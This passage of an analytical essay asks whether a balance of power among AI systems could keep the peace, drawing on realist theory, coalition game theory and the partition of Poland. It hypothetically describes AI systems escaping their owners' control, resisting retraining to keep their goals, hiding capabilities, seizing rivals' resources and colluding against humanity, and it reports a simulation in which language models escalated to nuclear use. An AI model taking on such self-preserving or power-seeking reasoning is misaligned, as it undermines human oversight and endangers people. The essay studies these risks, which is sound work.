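# Balance of power among many AI systems as a source of stability

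## What is the claim, and what would count as stability?

In a balance of power, no member of a group can dominate the rest, because the rest are strong enough, alone or together, to stop it. The idea comes from European diplomacy. According to Schvéd's *The First Partition of Poland and the Issue of the European Balance* (2021), the treaties of Utrecht (1713–1714) were the first to name it explicitly. Some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea. They expect that if several AI systems of similar strength exist with no authority above them, each will hold back because of how the others would respond, and that this could take the place of a world government or a single trusted overseer.

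A simple example shows how the restraint is supposed to work. Suppose three AI systems hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of all capabilities, the term in international relations for the resources and skills an actor can use in a contest with others. For AI systems, these might be computing hardware, money, and skill at breaking into computers. Suppose also that strength adds up when systems join forces. The largest system can beat either of the others alone, but if it attacks one and the other comes to help, its 40 percent faces their combined 60. It therefore does better to leave both alone, without anyone enforcing a rule. This assumes, among other things, that the third system would notice the attack in time and would help the victim instead of standing aside or asking for a share of the gains. Most of the dispute is about assumptions like these.

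If such a situation lasts, it is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest. If the largest system grows from 40 to 55 percent, it can defeat the other two even if they fight together. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. If it uses that lead, the result is a singleton, a single agent that no rival can stop. The usual account of how a system might grow this much involves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then widen when one would otherwise expect the followers to catch up.

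The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as any world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a large group of separate actors who had all come to hold the same values. Many AI systems could therefore form a singleton if they cooperated closely enough.

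Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours to limit the damage. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, or its reformers copy a neighbour. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, though he allowed that "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely if a singleton's drawbacks and risks outweighed its benefits.

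Naam and Wenger prefer a world with many AI systems. Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI still rests largely on thought experiments. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, Wenger hopes that artificial superintelligences (ASIs), systems far more capable than people, would deter one another much as nuclear powers have. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, leans the same way, though more as a forecast than a preference, and expects weaker systems to form coalitions against a leader. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) warns against relying on any such balance, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

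The question is relevant in late 2026 because several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have frontier models of similar capability. When one laboratory led by a wide margin, it was natural to picture a single winner. A close race is weak evidence for a lasting balance, because someone who expects a singleton would also predict a close race just before one system pulls away.

### Who the actors are

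The writers above do not all have the same actors in mind. Wenger and Yudkowsky are discussing AI systems that pursue goals of their own, possibly goals nobody intended. So are the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who assume, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, that the systems plan strategically and seek power. Naam instead describes a plural world in which billions of people and their organisations use many AI models as tools. An intermediate case is an AI system that acts with some independence but on behalf of a company or a state. Sometimes "AI powers" means the companies and states themselves.

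One premise is that no higher authority stands above the actors. International relations theorists call this condition anarchy, which in their usage doesn't mean disorder, and Kenneth Waltz built a well-known theory of how states behave on it. The premise is roughly true of states but false of companies, because courts and regulators can fine a company or close it down. Two AI developers that leave each other's data centres alone may therefore simply be obeying the law. An AI system that faithfully serves a company is in the same position as the company. Only systems that work for states, or that have escaped their owners' control, operate in something close to anarchy in this sense.

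Evidence about one kind of actor also applies poorly to another. Naam argues from history that plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for their members' freedom and well-being. That record is about people restraining other people, so it applies fairly directly to a world where people use AI as a tool. It is much less relevant to AI systems with their own goals, which may not need anything a free society provides. Yudkowsky's objection has the opposite limitation, because it concerns systems that can bargain for themselves, and a system that really serves its owner has nothing of its own to bargain for. Its owner might still collude with other owners, but that is a familiar problem that antitrust law exists to deal with.

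Deterrence also works differently for AI systems. A threat deters only if it endangers something the target wants to keep. A rival can threaten a state's cities or a company's revenue, but an AI system with copies on many machines may have little that a rival can credibly threaten to destroy.

We can't tell much from the number of AI systems about whether the world is multipolar unless we know whose goals they pursue. A thousand copies of one model that share one set of goals count as a single actor in a balance of power, but they might count as a thousand if each worked loyally for a different owner.

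### Four things called stability

Political scientists have had to define stability with some care, since almost any period of European history looks stable on one definition and unstable on another. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, treated it as a probability: the chance that a system of states keeps its essential characteristics, with no single nation becoming dominant, most members surviving, and no large-scale war. Their definition joins three conditions that can come apart:

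- Nobody dominates.
- No participant is eliminated. (Deutsch and Singer ask only that most survive.)
- There is no open conflict.

The debate about AI adds a further condition, that people are safe. The older definition omits it because a state's survival is a rough proxy, though sometimes a terrible one, for the safety of the people who live there. AI systems contain no people, so all of them could survive indefinitely even if every human died.

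Some of these conditions can hold while others fail. A singleton could deliver perfect peace because it dominates everyone. Takeovers could reduce ten AI systems to five without any of the five dominating the rest. Systems of equal strength could fight for years without any of them being dominated or eliminated, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty" of such a long and fruitless war.

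They still think people would be safer with many systems than with one, though their reasoning depends on which condition one cares about. Suppose each new AI system has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about ten percent of them will be aligned. With twenty systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

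The apparently large improvement to 88 percent depends on the twenty chances being independent. Developers who train on similar data with similar methods are likely to make the same mistakes, and if all twenty systems go wrong together, the advantage disappears. Also, on average only two of the twenty systems would be aligned, and they could protect people only if the other eighteen needed their cooperation or could not easily get around them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, but this is true of only some small states.

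Formal theorists also distinguish between the survival of the members and the preservation of their shares. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call an international system stable when no state faces the possible loss of its sovereignty. They use "resource stability" for a stricter condition, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. In the example of the three AI systems, suppose the leader seized some of the second system's hardware, and the shares moved from 40, 35 and 25 to 45, 30 and 25. Every system would still exist, and the other two together would still outweigh the leader, but the seizure would violate resource stability.

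Game theory supplies another notion that often passes for stability, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that no participant could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose two AI systems can each attack or hold back, with these results:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
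| A attacks | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because if both hold back, either one would fall from 10 to 6 by attacking. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, since if both attack, either one would fall from 3 to 2 by stopping. Showing that restraint is an equilibrium therefore does not show that AI systems would arrive at it. The definition also considers only one participant changing course at a time, but in a larger group two systems might turn on a third together. The table includes results only for A and B, not for people, so an outcome that ruins people can be an equilibrium as long as neither system gains by departing from it.

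A balance of power can protect all its members without any higher authority, at least on paper. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modeled states that each hold some quantity of a single resource and try to get as much of it as possible. A state's ability to overcome others is proportional to what it holds, and no outside party enforces agreements. They looked for the conditions under which every state keeps its sovereignty, and their main conclusion was that at least one such world exists, though an abstract one that they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This shows that the idea is coherent, but it leaves open whether AI systems would meet the conditions, and it applies only to those included in the model as players.

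### Poland among the powers

Eighteenth-century Poland shows most clearly what can happen to a party too weak to count as a player. By the middle of the century Europe had five great powers, France, Austria, Great Britain, Russia and Prussia, which contemporaries considered almost equal. The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was large but weak, and a single vote in its parliament could defeat any bill. Schvéd writes that many Polish nobles believed this weakness kept the country safe, because a weak buffer state was useful to all its neighbours. Several French and English diplomats agreed. Their view rested on a respectable balance-of-power argument that each neighbour would rather see Poland independent than in the hands of a rival.

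The neighbours found another solution, which Schvéd calls partition diplomacy. If nobody could prevent one state from taking land from a weaker neighbour, the other neighbours were entitled to a gain of about the same size. The easiest way to arrange this was to agree on the shares beforehand. Suppose three powers have 30 units of strength each and their victim has 10. If they divide the victim equally, each ends up with 33.3 and the ratio between them stays the same, so none has a balance-of-power reason to object.

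Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire had upset the balance in eastern Europe and threatened Austrian interests, and Frederick II of Prussia promoted dividing Polish land as the remedy. According to *The Partitions of Poland, 1772-1795*, from German History in Documents and Images, the treaty that Russia, Prussia and Austria signed in August 1772 took from the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth about a third of its population and almost a third of its land. Further partitions in 1793 and 1795 took the rest. France and Britain disapproved but did not act.

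During the partitions, no power came to dominate the others, and the three powers dividing Poland did not go to war with each other over its territory. Russia did invade Poland in 1792, and the partitioning powers crushed a Polish uprising in 1794, so Schvéd's claim that they did not fight Poland either is true only of the negotiations. Whether a participant was eliminated depends on whether Poland counted as one. Deutsch and Singer's test requires only that most members survive, so Europe could lose Poland and still pass. The balance harmed the Poles, because their country was divided to preserve it.

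A defender of the balance can reply that this was a corrupt version of it. In *The True Concept of a Balance of Power* (1806), Gentz defined the balance as an arrangement in which no state can violate another's independence or essential rights "without effective resistance from some quarter and consequent danger to itself". By that standard, Europe had no true balance in 1772, when the partition of Poland began. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim about AI much harder to establish, because comparable strength among the leading systems would no longer be enough. Some of them would also have to be willing to defend parties who could offer little in return.

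Poland is only one case, and Denmark and Portugal kept their independence through the same century among the same powers. Unlike Poland, people today also build and own the systems that make up the balance, and as long as they really control those systems, they have some influence over it. Joining a coalition, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend to the weak, is a less reliable protection. Poland signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790, but Prussia stood aside when Russia invaded two years later and took a share of Polish territory in 1793.

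## What does Waltz's theory say, and do AI systems fit it?

States with very different rulers, religions and economies have behaved in much the same way for centuries, so the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz looked for a cause in the situation they share. He thought that explanations based on the qualities of particular leaders left out something important. An example is blaming the character of Prussia's king or the cunning of his ministers when Prussia abandoned its Polish ally and then took Polish land. Waltz's theory, which he set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), is called structural realism or neorealism. It is probably the best-developed account of how a balance of power could arise without anyone arranging it, and anyone who expects a balance among AI systems needs such an account.

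### Structure, self-help and survival

Waltz took his model from economics. An economist who knows nothing about the managers of firms in a crowded market can still predict that the firms will sell at close to cost. None of them wants low prices, but any firm that charges much more loses its customers. Waltz's 1988 essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* proposes treating states in the same way, ignoring the differences among them and explaining what they do by their position in the system.

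That position depends on the structure of the system, which in Waltz's scheme has three parts:

- The ordering principle, which is hierarchy inside a country and anarchy among states.
- The functions of the units, "units" being Waltz's word for the actors. Under anarchy every state has to provide its own defence, taxation and law, so Waltz treated states as alike in function, however well or badly they perform.
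- The distribution of capabilities. States differ enormously in how much they can do, and the number of major powers gives the system its polarity.

Anarchy has lasted as long as there have been states, and Waltz thought it made states perform similar functions. In practice, then, only the distribution of capabilities changes. Most scholars of international relations still take this scheme for granted, but Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, argues that it is neither an accurate nor a useful way to describe political structures.

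Waltz's one premise about motive is that states want at least to survive. They may want much more, and his 1979 book allows that some may want to rule the world. A state that wants to survive and has no police force to call must protect itself, alone or with allies it cannot fully trust. Waltz called this self-help. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist and one of Waltz's main critics, explains that Waltz started from anarchy and the wish to survive and deduced that states will care greatly about their relative strength.

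Waltz's theory does not require states to be malicious. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, had traced much of the conflict in politics to a human desire for power. Waltz saw power only as a means, and thought a state could have too much of it as well as too little, because weakness may invite attack and great strength may frighten other states into arming and joining forces. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would not require a system to be malicious or even particularly ambitious.

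### How a balance forms without a plan

Suppose that three states have 40, 35 and 25 units of strength. The largest adds 20 units to feel safer. It now has 60, as much as the other two combined, so each of them has reason to worry and adds 10, thinking only of itself. The two smaller states now have 45 and 35, which together outweigh the largest by 80 to 60. The largest state's share of the total has risen from 40 percent to only about 43 percent, although the three have raised their combined strength by 40 percent. No state intended this result, and each would have preferred to be well ahead.

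The smaller states could also have formed an alliance instead of arming. Waltz counted both responses as balancing.

Some states will fail to respond, through laziness or bad judgement. Under competition, a state that neglects its defences may lose territory or its independence, so over time the important states tend to be the ones that kept up. States also imitate what works. Waltz gave an example in 1979. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France a few years later, the other large continental powers and Japan copied its military staff system. Because of these pressures, Waltz did not have to assume that governments calculate well. He only had to assume that bad calculation harms a state and that others can see the results. He also pointed out that states disappear much less often than firms do, so his argument depends a good deal on imitation.

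In the example, every addition of strength was defensive, yet each made somebody else less safe. Realists call this the security dilemma. It led Waltz to conclude that a state of war would exist even if every state sought "only to ensure their own safety", meaning that fighting could break out at any time. He thought that over the centuries it repeatedly would. He predicted that balances would recur, but not that they would bring peace. Europe's powers restored the balance against Napoleon and against Hitler by fighting enormous wars. Waltz's theory therefore does not predict that AI systems will leave one another alone because they are balanced.

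By 2000 the Soviet Union was gone and the United States had no equal. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz insisted that a new balance would form but admitted that his theory could not predict when. He also conceded that "balancing among states is not inevitable", because a dominant power may suppress it, as he thought the United States was doing in Europe. Historians and political scientists still argue about how regularly balances have formed.

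Waltz had two reasons for thinking that a dominant power would not stay dominant for long. Such a power weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, and weaker states worry about its future conduct even if it behaves well now. The second reason holds only if the weaker states survive long enough to act. Waltz noted that earlier great wars had left enough major powers to build a new balance. An AI system that could disable all its rivals within a week might leave none, and a theory that predicts a new balance at some unknown date would then be of little use.

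### Do AI systems meet the assumptions?

Waltz thought that groups other than nation states also behave this way. His 1988 essay lists tribes, petty principalities, empires and street gangs among the organisations that fight wars. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019), which tries to extend realism beyond the great powers, quotes an even broader claim, that "Realism merely requires anarchy" and the kind of unit makes no difference. This claim is too broad, because the mechanism above also relies on units that want to survive, can assess one another and can copy one another quickly enough.

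| Assumption | States | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Units want at least to survive | Nearly always true | Plausible for systems with long-term goals, but training might produce systems that accept shutdown |
| Each unit acts as one | A useful simplification | Unclear when a model runs as thousands of copies |
| Units do the same jobs for themselves | Roughly true | False so far, since people supply chips, power and repairs |
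| No authority stands above them | Mostly true | True only of systems beyond the reach of owners and governments |
| Rivals can judge their capabilities | Roughly, from armies and economies | Poorly, since a system may hide a skill until it uses it |
| Followers can copy leaders in time | Over years or decades | Very fast if software leaks, perhaps never if the leader's growth accelerates |

Software has no evolved fear of death, so any wish to survive has to come from its goals or its training. The usual argument is that survival is an instrumental goal, meaning it is useful for reaching almost any other goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) repeats the well-known illustration that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He then states the idea in terms of decision theory and asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals.

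As a simplified example, suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a system choose among nine others. If the system's goals are set at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90 percent chance that staying on is better for it. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of nine, the chance would be 99 percent.

The obvious objection is that developers do not pick goals at random. They could train a system to value being switched off on request, or to care only about its current task. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems support a version of instrumental convergence strong enough for the usual case that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. Waltz's theory requires only the much weaker assumption that a system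 usually avoids its own destruction, whether or not it wants power over anyone. Thorstad's criticism therefore does little to weaken the survival premise, though it does not support it either.

There is little evidence from AI systems' behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking, probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That explanation could account for almost any lack of evidence, and the review predates the systems of late 2026.

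If training doesn't give AI models a motive to defend themselves, competition would do so only if attacks by rival systems became a common cause of their removal. States that ignore their own safety risk disappearing. AI models disappear far more often than states, but mainly because their developers replace them with something better, which favours models that customers find useful and developers find manageable.

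Waltz knew that governments contain factions, but he treated each state as a single actor to keep the theory simple. That simplification is harder to defend for a model that runs as thousands of copies. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 faced its copy, nuclear weapons were in use by turn 4, and one side had defeated the other by turn 7. The two copies had the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, but opposite assignments. If copies count as one actor only while they share goals, an owner could quickly split one actor into several, or merge several into one, by changing the copies' instructions.

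It is also unclear what would count as survival for an AI system. Tarsney lists preserving its final goals as another likely instrumental goal for an agent, because an agent whose goals change will stop working for the old ones. A system that reasons this way might accept losing a data centre if copies elsewhere kept running, but strongly resist retraining that left all its hardware intact. It might even accept being replaced by a rival with the same goals, which few governments would do.

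Waltz's states are self-reliant and perform similar functions. Today's AI systems are far from this, since people run the chip factories and power stations, and many systems do only one job, such as forecasting the weather or screening loans. Writing about Japan, Waltz warned that a state with most but not all of the capabilities of a great power remains vulnerable to those that have what it lacks. An AI system that could break into almost any computer but could not replace a failed chip would be similarly vulnerable. Specialised systems that depend on one another would be more like firms with suppliers than great powers. General-purpose systems that also controlled factories would fit the theory much better.

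Waltz defines anarchy as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force". By that definition, an AI system that its owner can still switch off is not in anarchy. But the street gangs on Waltz's list also operate in countries with police. They fight partly because a gang can't report the theft of its drugs. Similarly, an AI system that had copied itself onto rented servers without permission couldn't turn to the authorities, because they would be hunting it, so it would have to protect itself against other such systems.

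This is a problem for anyone who wants the balance to protect people. As long as people can shut down every AI system, they are the higher authority, and any peace among the systems is probably due more to them than to a balance. Waltz's theory applies in full only after people have lost that power, and by then the systems may keep their balance at people's expense, as the great powers did when they divided Poland.

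Waltz observed that uncertainty about which states are stronger grows with the number of powers. The problem is worse among AI systems because their capabilities are harder to observe. Satellites can photograph a state's tanks but can't show how good an AI system is at finding software flaws, and a developer may keep its best model private. A weaker system might attack because it overestimated its own strength, or two systems might fail to notice that a third had passed them both.

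Whether imitation can maintain a balance depends on how long copying takes relative to how fast the leader grows. Suppose a leader's strength doubles every *D* months, and each of *k* followers copies everything the leader does with a delay of *L* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as strong as each follower, and the followers together are stronger than the leader only if that number is less than *k*. With two followers, the delay must be shorter than one doubling time.

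States have usually passed this test easily. Waltz pointed out that an economy growing at 7 to 9 percent a year, as China's was at the time, doubles in eight to ten years. If other states take three years to copy such a leader, it is about 26 percent stronger than each of them, and any two together are much stronger than it is. If AI capabilities doubled every six months, the same three-year delay would make the leader 64 times as strong as each follower. Two followers would have to copy the leader in less than six months for their combined strength to exceed its own.

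Copying software can be much faster than copying an army, though. A follower that stole the leader's weights might nearly match the leader overnight if it had enough hardware to run them. Recursive self-improvement may have the opposite effect, shortening the leader's doubling time until a once harmless delay becomes decisive. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes this point about middle-sized states, which might never catch up with the AI powers if models could rapidly improve themselves. The calculation also treats strength as a single quantity that can be added up, but two mediocre hackers may not equal one very good one.

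### Position against character

A structural theory is useful only if an actor's position predicts its conduct better than its character does. Payne's tournament is a rare direct test of this on AI systems. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games across seven crisis scenarios. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

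The results seem to count against Waltz's theory. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. In the same scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side slowly lost territory throughout. Greater strength also did not determine who won. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal in the open-ended games, by 57 percent to 43, but lost all of them against the other two models. In games with a deadline, its capabilities were the same, but it escalated much further and won 75 percent of the time. Payne concludes that behaviour depended more on which model was playing and how the crisis was framed than on material power.

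Waltz wrote in 2000 that his theory deals with the pressures on states, and that other theories have to explain how each government responds to them. GPT-5.2's defeats could then support his theory, because a realist would expect a player that held back among aggressive rivals to lose. But pressure changes behaviour only if somebody learns from the defeat or drops out. Neither happened in Payne's tournament, because nobody retrained or removed the loser between games.

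Outside a simulation, developers would decide what to change. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people reward answers they consider helpful and harmless, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, developers can shape an AI system's character more than anyone can shape a state's, and they might keep a restrained model in service even if it did badly against others. The evidence is limited. Each pairing played few games, newer models have replaced all three, and each game had only two players, so the tournament could not show whether weaker systems would join forces against a strong one.

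### Restraint or a bid for dominance

Even if AI systems met Waltz's assumptions well enough, realists would disagree about what to expect from them. Waltz is usually classed as a defensive realist. Defensive realists think that a sensible state seeks only enough power to be safe, because further gains would provoke other states into opposing it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, adopts this view of states and assumes that they act mainly to prevent threats to their survival.

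Mearsheimer's offensive realism starts from nearly the same assumptions as Waltz's theory but reaches a grimmer conclusion. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) argues that a state is safest when it has no equals, so a great power should take opportunities to move towards that position. No state can be sure what the others intend, or how much power will be enough in twenty years. Rivals may also be slow to unite against an aggressor, because each would rather leave the job to others. Mearsheimer thinks the oceans prevent any state from dominating the whole world, so the most a state can realistically hope for is to dominate its own region. No obvious natural barrier would confine an AI system to one region, because software can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Locked-down networks and a shortage of chips might still slow it.

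Whether restraint is safer for a system than trying to overpower its rivals depends a good deal on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a system cares only about surviving and has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed in each year it spends among rivals. Trying to overpower them would give it a 60 percent chance of permanent safety and a 40 percent chance of destruction. Restraint gives it about an 82 percent chance of surviving ten years, which is better than the gamble, but only about a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty, which is worse. The two options are equal at roughly 25 years. Governments face elections and coups and seldom plan that far ahead, but an AI system might.

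Open-ended goals also favor the offensive reading. A goal is open-ended if more resources always allow more progress toward it. *Institutional AI* gives the example of a system that only calculates digits of pi, which would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. Mearsheimer's states seek power out of fear, so a guarantee of safety would in principle satisfy them, but the pi calculator would keep seeking hardware even if it were perfectly safe. The offensive reading therefore fits such a system much better than the defensive one, and may even understate how much power it would seek. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a similar expectation as the natural first thought about power-seeking AI: a system with enough power to substantially control the future would use it to stop others from becoming as powerful. Defensive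 realism is a better guide to systems with limited goals, such as finishing a job and then stopping.

Tarsney proves that many choices cannot be ranked as giving more or less power unless we already know what the agent wants, so we can often predict very little from the fact that power is useful. We can predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Among well-matched AI systems, then, it would be hard to say in advance what a power-seeking system would do. As one system approaches a decisive strategic advantage, the prediction becomes firmer and the predicted outcome worse.

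A balance of power could still deter a system with open-ended goals, because an attack that will probably fail is a poor way to get more of anything. But only the low chance of success would restrain the system, so its rivals would have to keep that chance low for as long as it existed.

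## Would the weaker systems combine against the strongest?

If one AI system is stronger than any single rival, the rivals can keep its chance of success low only by acting together. Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that they probably would. He starts with a race in which several systems become highly capable at about the same time and the leader fails to turn its early lead into a decisive strategic advantage. The leader's edge should still grow, because a larger system has more resources to invest in growing. If nobody stopped it, it would eventually overwhelm the rest.

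Millidge doubts that the strongest system would come to dominate. He reasons from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. A person who gets ahead of the computer's empires usually stays ahead and wins. Human opponents, however, can see that the leader is likely to win, so they join forces against the leader, who could beat any one of them but loses to several at once. The alliances shift but eventually tend to settle into two blocs of almost equal strength, which fight each other until the game ends. If the games are a good guide, no AI system will dominate, but there will be a great deal of war.

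Millidge admits that games exaggerate how readily weaker players combine against the strongest. Players can talk to each other instantly and effortlessly, and most of them want only to win, so they treat a rival's gain as their own loss. Historical rulers waited weeks for letters and wanted many things besides relative power. Millidge thinks that until about the seventeenth or eighteenth century, the difficulty of holding a large empire together did more than hostile coalitions to prevent any one empire from ruling the world. He calls his whole discussion speculative. His argument also depends on growth being slow enough that the leader doesn't outgrow all its rivals combined before they act.

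AI systems would resemble the game players in one respect, since they could exchange messages in milliseconds. Their goals would determine whether they cared mainly about relative power. Millidge also expects them to suffer much less than human empires from internal disputes. If he is right, a leading AI system would lack a weakness that held back many conquerors, and stopping it would depend more on coalitions.

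### Which players are needed

The three systems in the earlier example hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of all capabilities. If a coalition needs more than half to win, any two of them can win together, since even the two weakest hold 60 percent. Each system is therefore a useful partner to both of the others.

Suppose four systems have 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent of the total strength. Any two of the larger three can win together, since even 30 and 25 make 55. Adding the smallest to a losing side never makes it win, because 40 and 5 make only 45. The other three don't need it, so they can divide it up, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland. People could be in the same position if they held resources that AI systems wanted but couldn't help any side win.

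A system's safety depends on more than its size. If four systems hold shares of 46, 30, 19 and 5 percent, the smallest can join the largest to form a majority of 51 percent. It can also join the two middle systems, raising their combined share from 49 to 54 percent. Either side therefore has a reason to want it as an ally, despite its small share.

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) uses this kind of reasoning in a game-theoretic account of the balance of power, in which leaders want to keep their countries sovereign as well as gain resources. A player is essential if at least one winning coalition would stop winning without it. Only essential players can always find a way to avoid elimination.

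A threatened system may be able to survive by giving resources away. Suppose three systems hold 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, and the two larger ones plan to destroy the smallest and share what it has. If they split the 25 units equally, the largest would have 52.5 and could then destroy its partner. The partner should therefore insist on taking 15 and giving the largest 10, so that each ends up with exactly 50. But the smallest can offer the largest the same 10 without a fight. If the largest accepts, the three hold 50, 35 and 15, and the smallest survives with more than half of what it had.

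The situation then stays as it is, because the leader has 50, the other two have 50 between them, and neither side can beat the other. The leader could invite one of the two to attack the other, but any gain would take the leader past half and let it defeat its partner, so the partner should refuse.

The victim protects itself by making the strongest player as strong as it can be without becoming unbeatable, which leaves a tiny margin for error. If the leader started with 42 percent but everyone believed it had 40, the transfer of 10 would create the dominant power that the victim was trying to avoid. Since AI systems' capabilities are hard to observe, a mistake of that size seems quite likely.

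Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, adds that the payment works only if the victim can complete it before the other attacker has a chance to respond. Otherwise the system with 35, about to face a leader with 50, would rather switch sides and join the victim, and the victim would prefer that too. AI systems could transfer money or control of rented computers almost instantly, which would make a payment easier to complete in time. But a system that hands over a skill, such as a hacking technique, still has its own copy. The leader gains and the giver loses nothing directly, so the total is no longer fixed and calculations based on shares become less useful.

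In these models the attackers' distrust of each other protects the victim, because each must worry about what its partner will do with the spoils. Wagner found that an international system may be less stable when its members are better able to make binding agreements. This is a problem for anyone who hopes AI systems could make their promises reliable, for instance by inspecting each other's code. If the two attackers could commit to splitting resources 52.5 to 47.5 and keeping the peace afterwards, the system with 25 could no longer rely on their distrust for protection.

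### Do strengths add up?

The coalition argument so far leaves out the strength that allies usually waste through delay, duplicated effort or mistrust. The systems with 35 and 25 have 60 between them, so they could lose up to a third of it and still match a leader with 40. If the leader grows to 48, the others have 52, and losing 8 percent of it would leave them weaker than the leader. A coalition that works together poorly might therefore succeed if it forms early but fail if it waits until the danger is obvious.

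How much the weaker systems gain by combining depends largely on which capability matters. Money adds up well, and so does computing hardware if the allies let each other use it, but skill often doesn't. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in a widely used program, and each of two rivals has a 50 percent chance. If the rivals search independently and share what they find, their combined chance is 75 percent, slightly better than the leader's. But if they learned from similar data and tend to miss the same flaws, their combined chance may be little better than 50 percent.

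The coalition may have a greater advantage in defence. When one ally finds a fix for a flaw, the others can use it with almost no extra work, so the group can be safer than its members' separate strengths would suggest. However, allies need connections to each other to share software and data, and an attacker that breaks into the weakest ally may be able to use them to reach the rest.

### How coalitions fail

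A coalition strong enough to restrain the strongest system may still not form, because each potential member leaves the job to the others. Realists call this buck-passing, and Mearsheimer expects it. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) uses the example of the 1930s, when some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to exhaustion.

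The system with 25 percent might reason the same way. If the other two fight and each loses 20 units, they fall to 20 and 15, and the bystander becomes the strongest. But if the leader wins quickly and takes everything its victim had, the bystander faces an opponent with 75. The temptation to stay out is greater when a coalition has more members than it needs. With shares of 30, 25, 25 and 20, any two of the smaller systems can beat the largest, so each would like to leave the fighting to the other two.

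Allies can also make the opposite mistake by committing too firmly. Before the First World War, Germany could not let Austria-Hungary fall, because it would then have stood alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia similarly depended on France. A reckless ally could therefore drag its partners into a war, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. If the system with 25 attacked the leader and lost everything, its ally with 35 would face a leader with 65. The ally would have to join the attack even if it thought it was stupid.

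Waltz's theory predicts that a world of several powers will be prone to both errors, but not which one will occur in a particular case. Christensen and Snyder think that depends on whether governments believe attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 governments wrongly believed that attack did, so they thought an ally might collapse within weeks and needed immediate support. By the late 1930s they wrongly favoured defence, and it seemed safe to let an ally hold out alone for a while.

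AI systems would have to make the same judgement without any record of earlier wars between systems like themselves. If attacks looked quick and decisive, this theory would predict tight alliances and a risk that any fight would spread to everyone. If defences looked strong, it would predict delay. The explanation also relies on Europe's checkerboard geography, and AI systems that can reach each other over the same networks don't have neighbours in that sense.

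Some weaker actors bandwagon, or join the stronger side, out of fear or for a share of the winnings. Most scholars of international relations have expected states to balance against the stronger side, but Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, points out that the people who conduct foreign policy have usually expected bandwagoning. The leader, with 40 units, could offer the system with 25 part of whatever they take from the system with 35. By Niou and Ordeshook's logic, the smaller partner should demand 25 of the 35 units, so that both finish with 50. A system that expected to lose anyway might settle for less, but it would then have to trust a partner strong enough to destroy it.

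Finally, the weaker systems may disagree about which system is the threat. Suppose the system with 35 is improving faster than the leader but hides this. The system with 25 would then have good reason to help it against the leader, but would be helping the more dangerous of the two.

### Did states combine in the past?

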